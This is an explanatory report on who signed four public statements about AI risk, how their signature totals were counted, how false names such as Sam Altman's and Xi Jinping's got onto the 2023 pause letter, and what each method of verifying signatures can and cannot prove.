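# Who signed the AI risk statements, and how their signatures were checked

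## Which AI risk statements are in question, and who could sign them?

Since March 2023, AI researchers, company executives and public figures have signed a series of short public statements about severe risks from artificial intelligence. The texts run from a single sentence to about a page, and none contains new evidence, so their weight comes from the signers. A reader who cannot judge the technical question can at least see who takes it seriously. How useful that is depends on who had the chance to sign, who approached them, and whether the names are real.

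This report covers four statements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of autumn 2025. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised the extinction statement of May 2023. The fourth statement, Pacing the Frontier, dates from July 2026 and was signed by people who work at AI companies.

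### The four statements

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the same month as the letter. Its signers want the pause to be public and verifiable, and want governments to impose a moratorium if the labs cannot agree on one quickly. They do not ask for a halt to AI development in general. Institute staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

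The letter had 31,810 signatures on 3 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's index of its letters, *FLI Open Letters*, showed the same total on 30 May 2026, and *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that the count had passed 30,000 by the first anniversary. So nearly everyone who signed did so in the first year, although the form is still open. An older letter from the institute, against autonomous weapons, has more signatures (34,378).

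The institute dates the pause letter 22 March 2023, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature 29 March. (Mila is the Quebec AI research centre that Bengio founded.) Both dates make sense if the page went up under embargo on the 22nd and the letter launched publicly about a week later. The institute has confirmed that there was an embargo and that someone broke it.

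The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May 2023. It says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't name a policy or an actor. The center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern, so that each of them would know that the others were worried and that the others knew this too.

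The Center for AI Safety statement has no official total of signatories. A copy of its page from 31 May 2023, one day after the launch, shows more than 260 names, while a copy from 15 January 2026 shows 50. The page almost certainly just displays less of the list, rather than reflecting mass withdrawals, since most of the 50 were at the top of the list in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a slightly looser definition, with "most" in place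 of "essentially all".

The best date for the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is 22 October 2025, the day of its public launch, although the institute's website gives 22 September. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported that the institute had published it "on Wednesday", and a forum user reposted it on Thursday 23 October. The 22nd of October was a Wednesday, while the 22nd of September was a Monday. September may be a slip for October, or the institute may have set up the page then to gather its first names. The website's dates are a poor guide to launches in any case. Its press release announcing the statement "today" is dated 27 March 2026, and its index of letters dates a 2015 letter on AI research priorities four months later than another letter that cites it as an inspiration.

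The number of signatures is harder to establish. The launch announcement mentioned hundreds of initial signers. Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000 signatures soon afterwards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gave a figure of over 50,000 by 20 November 2025. The statement's own site showed 71,390 on 26 July 2026, while the institute's main site showed 134,015 on both 17 June and 3 August. Neither site explains the gap. The smaller figure includes 5,000 signatures from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō, so the larger one might include more petitions of that kind, but this is a guess. The larger figure did not change in seven weeks, which suggests that it is not a live count. The smaller figure is safer to cite, with a note about the discrepancy.

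In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worry that AI systems will take over AI research, and that progress will then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don’t want a pause". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

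This list had 1,134 signers on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). A copy of the page from the next day shows 1,171. The latest figure is 1,324, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on 2 August 2026.

### Three ways of recruiting signers

Anyone could sign either of the Future of Life Institute's two statements. The pause letter's page had a form for visitors to fill in, and a schoolteacher's name would count as much toward the total as a professor's. The total therefore depends heavily on publicity. It can show that many people saw a statement and agreed with it, but not, by itself, that any of them know about AI, so the institute's announcements lead with names rather than the number of signatures.

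The Center for AI Safety also had a form on its page, but it published only the names of people it judged to be experts or otherwise notable. Nearly every published name is labeled either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". On the day after launch, the second label covered physicists, philosophers, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. The center also decided who belonged under which label, and the distinction is not always obvious. For example, it lists Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as an AI scientist, but Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as a notable figure.

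Only employees of AI companies could sign Pacing the Frontier, whatever their job, so the list includes chief scientists as well as a recruiter at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, counted signers from nearly a dozen firms. Most work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, but some work at Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller company Thinking Machines. Limiting a list to employees excludes even eminent academics with no company post, but it lets outsiders at least estimate how many people were eligible, which is impossible when anyone in the world may sign.

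The same person can therefore appear as an academic on one list and as an industry employee on another. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Three years later she signed Pacing the Frontier as a vice-president for AI research at Meta. Anca Dragan made a similar move from Berkeley to Google. Anyone who adds the lists together, or compares the academics on one with the industry employees on another, will count some people twice.

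### Why organisers collect the first names in private

All four statements had prominent signers at or very near publication because organisers had approached them beforehand. Apart from those who helped with the drafting, the signers of the pause letter learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. The superintelligence statement had "initial signatories". Bloomberg reported that employees were circulating Pacing the Frontier before it came out, and it could hardly have opened with 1,134 signers otherwise.

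One reason is press coverage. An unsigned statement is not news, and The Next Web wrote of Pacing the Frontier, "The names are the story." A list that started empty and filled over a month would miss the few days when journalists were paying attention.

Another reason is the risk to the signers. A researcher who is the first to say publicly that AI may be catastrophic takes a professional risk, and an employee who says so about their employer's product takes a larger one. The risk to each is much smaller when several hundred colleagues sign publicly on the same morning, but someone first has to recruit those colleagues privately and be able to tell each of them who else is signing. The Center for AI Safety's remark about the difficulty of voicing concerns is consistent with this, as is a comment on Pacing the Frontier by John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. He wrote that he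 signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

The wording also has to be final before anyone signs, because it isn't fair to hold people to a sentence that changed after they signed it. A private round lets organisers find out which words the people they most want will accept. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes a trade-off between how much such a letter spells out and how many important people will sign it. He thinks Pacing the Frontier made about the best compromise available, and cites its use of "pacing" instead of "pause" and its choice not to state the full scope of the danger. This is an outsider's reading, but it fits what the drafters published.

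The private round has drawbacks. Organisers choose whom to approach, so the first signers reflect the organisers' contacts and judgement as well as opinion in the field. Secrecy can also fail. When the pause letter got out before its embargo ended, people added false names to it.

### Submitted, published, verified and featured signatures

"Signed by" can refer to any of four things, and the differences matter for every figure above.

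A submitted signature is an entry that someone has sent in. People who submitted the extinction statement's form were told only that the center had received their submission. At that stage, nobody has confirmed that the sender is the person named, and the organiser may decline to publish the name.

A published signature is one that the organiser has put on the public list. It may differ from what the signer sent. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed Pacing the Frontier with his real name, and that the organisers thought it "cooler" to list him under the pseudonym. A signature may also be published by mistake, and the pause letter's page still gives an address people can write to if theirs was listed in error.

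A verified signature is one that the organiser has checked by some stated method. The Future of Life Institute uses the word only for the published names it has confirmed through direct contact or the person's own public declaration online. It puts all published names through lighter screening, such as email confirmation. By contrast, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified signatories" of Pacing the Frontier, which was the whole published list at the time.

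A featured signature is one that the organiser displays first. Pacing the Frontier's page opened with 20 of its 1,171 signers, and most of the 20 were founders, executives or well-known researchers. Someone who reads only those names gets a very different picture of the list from someone who reads all of it. The organiser also chooses the order and can change it. On 31 May 2023 Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University came directly after Dawn Song on the extinction statement; by January 2026 the congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates were listed between them. The distinction between featured and other signatures mattered most for the pause letter. After the false entries came to light, the institute vouched that the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not vouch for the thousands below.

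The headline totals do not all measure the same thing. The total for Pacing the Frontier is the number of published entries, including those from people who withheld their names. A plain-text copy of the list from launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, who are listed only by employer. The Future of Life Institute gives only a total for each of its two statements and does not separate verified signatures from unverified ones.

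| Statement | Who could sign | Size (date of page copy or report) | Anonymous signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Anyone, through an open form | 31,810 (3 August 2026) | No provision stated |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Experts and notable people whom the organiser accepted | No official total; more than 260 names (31 May 2023) | No provision stated |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Anyone | 71,390 (26 July 2026) or 134,015 (3 August 2026) | No provision stated |
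| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,324 (2 August 2026) | Yes; 267 of 1,134 at launch |

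## How did false names get onto the pause letter?

When the pause letter leaked, the Future of Life Institute's page for it already had a working signature form, and people used the form to sign as somebody else. At that point, new names could appear on the public list before anyone had checked them. The Guardian gave much the same explanation in a report of 1 April 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's summary, *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

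### What happened between 28 and 31 March

The earliest false names on record are those of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the technology site Pirate Wires, that both names were at the top of the list before the press embargo ended. Altman's was more startling because he appeared to be calling on his own company to stop training its next model. When Gorrell asked the institute about the names, its vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the signatures "were fake" and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out.

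Gorrell's article is undated, but he counted just over 1,100 signatures. That count fits Wednesday 29 March, which would put Aguirre's reply on Tuesday evening. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, also reported that Altman's name had appeared briefly and then disappeared, and that no OpenAI employee had signed as of Tuesday.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disowned his supposed signature on Twitter. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* quotes his tweet: "Nope. I did not sign this letter." He added that he disagreed with the letter's premise. A tweet's ID number encodes when it was posted, and LeCun posted his at 02:55 UTC on 29 March, or 10:55 on Tuesday evening in New York. TIME published its story at 04:01 UTC, one minute after midnight in New York. Embargoes often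 end at midnight, so LeCun probably denied signing about an hour before the official launch.

A midnight launch would also explain why sources disagree on the publication date, since at midnight in New York it was still Tuesday in California. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gives the date as Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) gives it as Wednesday.

Gorrell wrote that Altman's name reappeared after the embargo had lifted and the letter was spreading on Twitter, even though Aguirre had already told him that the vetting was tighter. Gorrell is the only source for this second appearance. An institute spokesperson told Reuters on 29 March that Altman had not signed (*Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, 2023). Gorrell also wrote that the rapper Ja Rule's name seemed to have appeared at the top of the list, which he treated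 as a prank.

Someone also signed as Xi Jinping, the president of China. The entry, as readers copied it, gave his country as the "Poeple's Republic of China", followed by several of his foreign decorations. Vice reported that impostors had entered names including Xi, Altman and LeCun before the institute cleaned up the list. According to ITPro, Semafor journalist Louise Matsakis noticed that other names were disappearing too.

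The institute then stopped displaying new names. Gorrell reproduced a notice from the letter's page, where the institute said it was still collecting signatures but would not show them until its vetting had caught up. It gave "high demand" as the reason and did not mention false names. Vice described the same pause as part of the clean-up. The two reasons are compatible, since a large number of entries makes impostors harder to catch.

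### Which names were confirmed as false

Press reports tended to call all these entries "fake", but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Name | When it was on the list | Evidence that it was false | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Before the embargo ended, and reportedly again afterwards | Aguirre called it fake; a spokesperson told Reuters that he had not signed | Confirmed false by the institute |
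| Bill Gates | Before the embargo ended | Aguirre called it fake | Confirmed false by the institute |
| Yann LeCun | By the evening of 28 March, New York time | His own tweet, quoted by ITPro | Confirmed false by LeCun |
| Xi Jinping | Around the launch | Vice reported an impersonation; the entry was absurd on its face | Almost certainly false, with no known denial from Xi |
| Ja Rule | After the launch, apparently | Gorrell treated it as a prank | Doubted |
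| Others, unnamed | From the launch onwards | Matsakis saw names disappear | Removed without explanation |

The lack of a denial matters less for Xi, since nobody seriously thinks he signed, than for the unnamed people in the last row. A name might have disappeared because it was false, because a real signer had second thoughts, or because the institute removed it while checking. ITPro wrote that "others" had followed LeCun in denying that they signed, but named none of them.

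The institute added to the confusion by answering two separate complaints under one heading. Its FAQ covers both why some signatories "have hedged their responses" and why others say they never signed. Some people had signed but disagreed with parts of the text, which raises the question of what a signature means, while LeCun had not signed at all.

### What the institute said, and what it vouched for

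In its FAQ, dated 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute attributed the false names to a leak. It said someone had shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before the institute was ready to publish it widely. The institute said it had since improved its process, but didn't explain how. It also didn't say who was responsible or how many false entries it had found.

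The leak explains the early entries well, but not Ja Rule's name or the return of Altman's, since Gorrell saw both after the embargo had ended. The other cause was that the form displayed names without a check. The leak brought visitors to the form sooner than planned, but the launch would have brought far more a few hours later, including the pranksters, if names still appeared unchecked. Checking entries before displaying them deals with this whether or not a link leaks.

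The FAQ's assurance covered only the names at the top of the list, and so did the notice that Gorrell copied, in which the institute said it had directly and independently verified the signatures near the top. Neither text says where the top ends. Neither says that the remaining names were false, of course, but nobody was in a better position than the institute to vouch for them. (Its later system of two levels of verification keeps a version of this distinction.)

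Vice reported that the institute had confirmed that "all signatories" had been "independently verified through direct communication". This may refer only to the well-known signers and AI company employees listed just before it. Taken literally, it would contradict the notice on the letter's own page, and the institute could hardly have contacted everyone on the list while it was still pausing the display to catch up. Perrigo, reporting at the same time, wrote that TIME could not verify that all the signatures were genuine.

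False signatures for Altman and Gates appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. The page may have shown the newest entries first, or someone at the institute may have moved the two names up, believing they were real. The second would be the more serious mistake, because a staff member would have seen the name of OpenAI's chief executive on a letter aimed largely at OpenAI and let it through. No published account establishes which happened. The assurance of 31 March therefore applies to the list after the clean-up, not to copies from the days before.

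### Why the published totals differ

The pause in displaying names helps to explain why the list grew so unevenly in its first week. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gave over 1,100 signatures on Tuesday night. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023), in Fortune, gave "more than 1,200" on Thursday morning, an increase of only about 100 even though the letter had been international news all Wednesday. By Friday 31 March the count had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. These counts would fit a backlog of undisplayed names that built up on Wednesday and that the institute then began to release, though it did not announce when it resumed displaying names.

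The institute's FAQ says that more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors had signed. Unless many people were both, these two groups alone account for at least 3,300 signatures, yet Reuters counted only about 1,800 in total on 31 March. The same gap between submitted and published signatures probably explains the difference, as the institute may have been counting entries that it had received but not yet displayed. It also describes the FAQ as a live document, so it may have added these numbers after 31 March.

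Vice's figure is even further off, at more than 30,000 signers. The article refers to a press conference "on Wednesday", which suggests that Motherboard published it in launch week. Either nearly all the letter's eventual signers had submitted their names within days and the institute took much longer to process them, or an editor updated the number later. In both cases, the figure cannot be compared with the 1,100 or 1,800 names that other journalists could see on the page.

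Less is known about later totals. One copy of the letter's page shows 33,705 signatures, 1,895 more than the 31,810 on the copy of August 2026. The Future of Life Institute takes requests for corrections, but it doesn't say how many signatures it has removed or explain the lower total. There is no evidence that the difference came from deleting false entries. The institute might have removed duplicates, signatures that were never confirmed by email, or the names of people who asked to come off.

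A mid-2023 paper put the number at "over 50,000". This is the hardest figure to believe because it is well above every total the institute is known to have given, including the "more than 30,000" that Aguirre gave the following March. It might count raw submissions or be a mistake. The figure is not reliable enough to cite without a dated source.

### How much the false names changed

Journalists named five false or doubtful entries when the list had more than 1,100, which is less than half of one percent. This is a minimum, perhaps well below the true number, because people spotted these entries by recognising the names. LeCun has a large following on Twitter and could correct the record within hours, but a false entry for a lecturer at a small university could have stayed up for months, and the lecturer might never have heard of it. The known cases are therefore little help in estimating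 how many false names there were among ordinary signers.

The false names also do not cast doubt on the signatures of the prominent people who really signed, because the evidence for those signatures does not depend on the form. According to Gorrell, the Reuters journalist Krystal Hu confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, had signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, vouched for Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio's institute, Mila, also announced his signature, and he defended the letter at a press conference. Gary Marcus, an AI critic and professor at New York University, and Simeon Campos, head of the startup SaferAI, told Perrigo why they had signed.

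Two of the false names were Altman's and LeCun's. Altman's would have made it look as if the head of the leading AI company accepted that his own work should stop, and LeCun's as if even a leading sceptic of such warnings had changed his mind. Someone who saw the list on the Tuesday evening and never saw a correction could have been left with a false idea of who supported a pause.

The greater harm was to trust in the rest of the list. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they were "shocked" by some of the names, thought the list "basically impossible to vet", and so "didn't trust any of it". Their remarks were anonymous, and nobody measured how common the reaction was. Their distrust was reasonable for the hundreds of unfamiliar names, which the institute would not vouch for either, but it went too far for Musk or Bengio, whose signatures a reader could confirm elsewhere. The Asia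 Business Daily still had "Fake Signatures" in its headline in April, after the institute had cleaned up the list and published its explanation.

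## How are signatures checked, and what does each check prove?

A signature raises four separate questions: whether the sender controls the email address on the form, whether the sender is the person named, whether that person works where the entry claims, and whether that person agreed to the text. A check that settles one can leave the other three open, so the word "verified" means little until the organiser explains the method.

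| Check | Control of an address | Identity | Affiliation | Assent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation link | Yes | No | No | Only from whoever reads that mailbox |
| Spam and duplicate filters | No | No | No | No |
| Human review | No | Weakly, by removing absurd entries | Weakly | No |
| Direct contact | Usually | Yes, if the organiser finds the person independently of the form | Sometimes | Yes |
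| Public declaration | No | Yes, if the account or website is really theirs | Sometimes | Yes |
| Company email address | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but not the job | Yes, from the account holder |
| Other proof of employment | No | Usually | Yes, if genuine and current | Weakly |

### Confirmation links and automatic filters

A confirmation link is the easiest check to run. The site emails a link to the address the signer entered, and the signature counts only if someone opens the link. An impostor who enters the victim's real address fails, because the message goes to the victim. But an impostor can open a free email account in the victim's name and click the link from there. Confirmation links would probably have stopped only the least determined pranksters who signed the pause letter as other people in March 2023.

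How much a link proves therefore depends on who issues the email address. Anyone can get a Gmail address in any name, while a university normally gives accounts only to its own staff and students. Readers can sometimes see the domain and judge this for themselves. The website of the superintelligence statement carries the legal documents of OpenLetter.net, a platform for hosting open letters. Under Survival and Flourishing .Com's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the platform publicly shows the domain of each signer's address (such as "gmail.com") and any social media profiles the signer has linked, but keeps the full address private.

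The organisers of the extinction statement verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center did not mark which check each name had received. Its staff had probably been in personal contact with people like Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, and most of the less famous signers probably only clicked a link. Someone helping the organisers explained on a forum that signers had to confirm a work email address, which is much better evidence of identity than an address of any kind. The same person said that some entries still looked doubtful after confirmation and needed further checking, because the team could not tell whether the address belonged to the person named.

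Spam filters can reject entries that contain web links or gibberish, or that arrive in bulk from one source, and duplicate filters can flag two entries with the same address or name. The Future of Life Institute applies both to every signature it publishes. These filters keep rubbish off a list, but they can't distinguish a well-written false entry from a real one.

Spam sometimes gets onto signature lists. The Budapest Open Access Initiative, a declaration in favour of free access to research that has nothing to do with AI, lists 1,944 organisations under *View Organization Signatures*. The first is bitcoin spam with a link in it, and a little further down, among the universities and medical journals, is an entry called "Loaded Money".

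Duplicate filters can count one person with two email addresses twice, or mistake two people called Wei Zhang for one. Combining petitions makes duplicates harder to catch, because someone who signed both the superintelligence statement and Ekō's petition would count twice in the Future of Life Institute's smaller total unless the two organisations compared addresses. A forum user who shared the Future of Life Institute's statement at its launch guessed that Ekō's version involved less checking in exchange for more privacy. If that guess is right, the 5,000 signatures that came through Ekō are weaker evidence than the rest.

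### Review by people

The Future of Life Institute promises in its notice on verification that a member of its "data vetting team" reviews every published signature. A human reviewer can notice errors that a filter cannot, such as an entry under a head of state's name that misspells his country. If a professor has a staff page, the reviewer can check that the professor exists and holds the post, but it is much harder to find out whether the professor filled in the form.

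Review also takes time. At one minute per entry, one person would need about 530 hours, or more than 13 working weeks, to read the 31,810 signatures that the Future of Life Institute lists for the pause letter. A minute is enough to spot a joke entry and perhaps search for a name, but not to write to the person and wait for an answer. Organisers who want to check a long list more thoroughly have to concentrate on the signatures that would do the most damage if fake.

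OpenLetter.net instead has signers check one another. Under its *Privacy Policy*, users may rate whether other signers are who they claim to be and how notable they are, and the platform may use these ratings to order the list or hide entries. To combine the authenticity ratings, it uses an algorithm based on a method published in 2016 for networks of people who rate each other. The method gives each person two scores, one for how trustworthy they appear to others and one for how reliable they are as a rater. Ratings from reliable raters count for more, and a rater's reliability score rises when their ratings agree with the resulting trustworthiness scores. Because each set of scores depends on the other, the computer recalculates both until they settle.

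Rating signatures this way can cover far more entries than a small team could check. But the raters usually know only what a signer's profile shows, so they may doubt a real person who has no social media accounts and accept an impostor who has copied a photograph and a biography. A group of false accounts could also vouch for each other, and the algorithm would have little evidence against them if few genuine signers rated them.

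It isn't clear how much of this applied to the superintelligence statement. The documents describe what the platform may do with any letter, and the dated ones are from 2023 and early 2024, well before the statement came out. Survival and Flourishing .Com, the company that runs the platform, bans impersonation in its *Terms of Service* (2024) but accepts no duty to review what users post. It warns that if an entry is visible, "it means only that we have not deleted it". Companies write terms like these to limit their liability, so they don't show whether anyone reviewed the entries.

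### Direct contact and public declarations

The two checks behind the Future of Life Institute's label "verified" are also the two that can settle identity and assent together.

With direct contact, the organiser asks the person whether they signed, and the check's reliability depends heavily on how the organiser reaches them. If staff write to an address from a university's website, or call someone they already know, an impostor cannot answer. If they write to the address on the form, they may be corresponding with the impostor, and the check is no better than a confirmation link. The institute does not specify in its notice which contact details it uses. This problem rarely arises for people the organiser approached before publication, because the organiser started the conversation. The first signers are therefore usually the best-attested names on a list.

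Direct contact leaves the evidence in the organiser's inbox, but readers can check a public declaration for themselves. The signer states on a known account, or on an employer's website, that they have signed, and the organiser links to the statement. Yann LeCun's denial in March 2023 was convincing because he posted it on an account widely known to be his.

Declarations can still mislead, because hackers can take over an account, a parody account can look real, and someone can praise a letter without signing it. *Pacing the Frontier* had 76 personal comments from signers on the day after its launch, but they appear on the organisers' page, so each is only as trustworthy as the signature beside it. A signer who repeats the comment on their own account adds evidence that they signed, as roon did when he wrote about how he came to be on the list.

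The Future of Life Institute's notice explaining its two levels of verification also appears word for word on *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), the list for a much older letter about AI research. The institute evidently uses one undated text across its website. The text may describe how staff handle signatures now, and they may or may not have rechecked entries from 2015 or from the first chaotic days of the pause letter. A "verified" label on a particular name is good evidence whenever staff added it, but the promise about "all published signatures" is weaker evidence for old entries than for new ones.

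### Company addresses and other proof of employment

Organisers of employee statements need to check affiliation, because these statements depend on the signers working at particular companies. If a signer clicks a confirmation link sent to a company email address, that is good evidence that they work there. It is usually also evidence of their name, because the employer has already established who its staff are and usually puts their names in their addresses.

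The link proves only that someone currently has an account on the company's system. Contractors and consultants often have one, and a departing employee may keep one for a few days. The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* includes a consultant to Anthropic and the head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. Both are close to a frontier company, but whether both count as "employees" of one depends on how strictly the reader defines the word. An email address also doesn't show what someone does. Someone with a Google address could work in cloud sales or be a research scientist at DeepMind, and the job titles on the list may be only what signers typed.

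The other difficulty is privacy. Employers can usually read mail on their own systems, or at least see who sent it, which may put off the employees who most want to stay anonymous. So organisers may accept other proof, such as a photograph of a staff badge or a payslip, sent from a private address. This avoids the employer's systems, but badges can be out of date, documents can be forged or borrowed, and the organiser then holds sensitive files. Signers of Pacing the Frontier reportedly had to give a company email address or other proof of employment, though it is not clear what other proof the organisers accepted or how many signers used it.

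ORCID is a register that gives each researcher a permanent ID number and a public profile. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page lets signers either log in through ORCID or confirm an email address. An ORCID login shows that the signer controls the profile. A profile with twenty years of publications is hard to fake convincingly, but an empty one proves very little, because anyone can register and researchers can enter their own employment. Confirming an email address has a similar limit. Signers with an institutional address get a badge for it, but the site only suggests an affiliation, which they can change before signing.

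The best evidence of how employment checks perform in practice comes from a letter on another subject. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the two companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and reported that all came from verified current employees. About half were anonymous. The organisers did not work at either company.

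Unusually, the organisers published their errors along with their procedure. They had listed one false signature, which they removed within ten minutes, and counted two people twice. Three errors on a list of at least 450 is less than one percent, and the quick removal suggests that somebody was watching the page. These are only the errors they found, and as with the pause letter, false entries under obscure names are the most likely to have escaped notice. Still, they gave readers more to go on than the Future of Life Institute did in March 2023, when it said little more than that its process had improved.

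### Anonymity and duplicates

Readers can't check an entry like "Anonymous, Google". The organiser can, but only by learning who the signer is, and then has to decide whether to keep a record of it.

Keeping the record is risky for the signer. Someone could steal it, a court could order the organiser to hand it over, or a volunteer could be careless. Deleting it after the check removes these risks, and a nervous employee may refuse to sign on any other terms. But then the organiser has nothing to compare later entries with. Suppose an engineer signs anonymously on Monday, decides on Thursday that she is willing to be named, and signs again. A duplicate filter will find the match if the organiser still has Monday's record. Otherwise, the list counts her twice, and no later audit can discover the error.

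Deletion also prevents other corrections. An organiser who later learns that a batch of badge photographs was forged cannot tell which entries relied on those photographs. And if someone asks to withdraw an anonymous signature, the organiser cannot confirm that that person signed.

The organiser can partly solve this by replacing each email address with a coded fingerprint, produced by a formula that is hard to reverse and always gives the same result for the same address. Two entries from one address would then match. But company addresses follow a pattern, so anyone who obtained the fingerprints, along with any secret key used in the formula, could run a whole staff directory through it and see which names match. The method also misses a person who signs twice, once from a work address and once from a private address with a badge photograph. It might be better for a trusted outsider, such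 as a law firm, to hold the identities for a fixed period and then destroy them. This would leave time for an audit, but signers would have to trust one more party.

Pseudonyms fall between named and anonymous signatures. When a pseudonym is well known, as roon's is, thousands of people can recognise the signer and would notice if he denied signing, even if they don't know his legal name. Other entries in the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* are single words, such as "Jun" at Google and "Shu" at Anthropic, which may be nicknames or the only names these signers use. The copy's total of 867 named signers appears to include these entries. The organisers may know who these people are, but an outsider would hardly know whom to ask for confirmation.

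### Real signatures that appear late or never

Checks that keep out false names also delay or lose some real ones. Soon after the extinction statement came out, a forum commenter complained that the organisers seemed to have published no new names since at least the day before the announcement. He had asked people to sign, and some were annoyed not to find their names on the list. He also thought the delay defeated part of the purpose, because an academic who is privately worried about AI learns little from Hinton's signature but could benefit from knowing that someone in the next department had signed.

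The person helping the organisers replied that they had added names since the launch and that a team was working around the clock. Deciding who was notable enough to publish, which is separate from checking whether a signature was real, caused some of the delay. The confirmation email also caused delay because some signers hadn't noticed it, so the center made it more eye-catching and added a warning to the form that people should expect one. The commenter accepted that checking takes work, but thought the center should have found more volunteers for the first few days, since public attention would fade quickly. That criticism seems fair, though leaving names out is easier to forgive than publishing false ones, because the center could add a missing professor the following week.

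Some people who try to sign never make it onto a list because they don't confirm their email address in time. Signers who open the Center for AI Safety's confirmation link too late see an apology and a request to try again, and those who have lost interest by then are left off. The Leiden Declaration's links expire after only 20 minutes, and its *Verify by Email* warns that institutional mail filters sometimes hold automated messages. These filters affect the addresses that are most useful as evidence. Nobody has published figures on how many signers these statements lost this way, but even an accurate list undercounts the people who tried to sign.

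In the LessWrong discussion *FLI open letter*, a commenter who had helped run an earlier petition estimated from experience that having someone check emails would delay high-profile names by 6 to 48 hours and would preserve trust that the names were real. If this is about right, the pause letter could have avoided its most embarrassing entries by delaying such names a day or two.

### What an audit could establish

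None of these procedures measures what share of the signatures on a finished list is false. An independent auditor could estimate that share by picking names at random, contacting each person without using the contact details on the form, and asking whether they signed.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of the 31,810 names on the pause letter, reaches all 300 people, and every one confirms signing. If 1% of the list were false, the chance of drawing 300 real names in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the auditor would probably have detected a false share of 1% or more. More exactly, the upper limit *p* on the false share at 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.99%. That is about 316 names on the whole list, though the true number could be zero.

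If the auditor finds no false signatures, the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 confirmations. A single denial among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%, or some 500 names.

Many signers would not answer the auditor. The pause letter is more than three years old, and some of its signers have changed jobs, abandoned their email accounts or died. The auditor would then have to assume something about those who didn't answer, and the result would depend heavily on that assumption.

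| Replies from 300 people, all confirming | Upper limit if the silent are like the rest | Upper limit if all the silent are false |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% (about 320 names) | 1.0% (about 320 names) |
| 290 | 1.0% (about 330 names) | 5.6% (about 1,800 names) |
| 180 | 1.7% (about 530 names) | 45% (about 14,300 names) |

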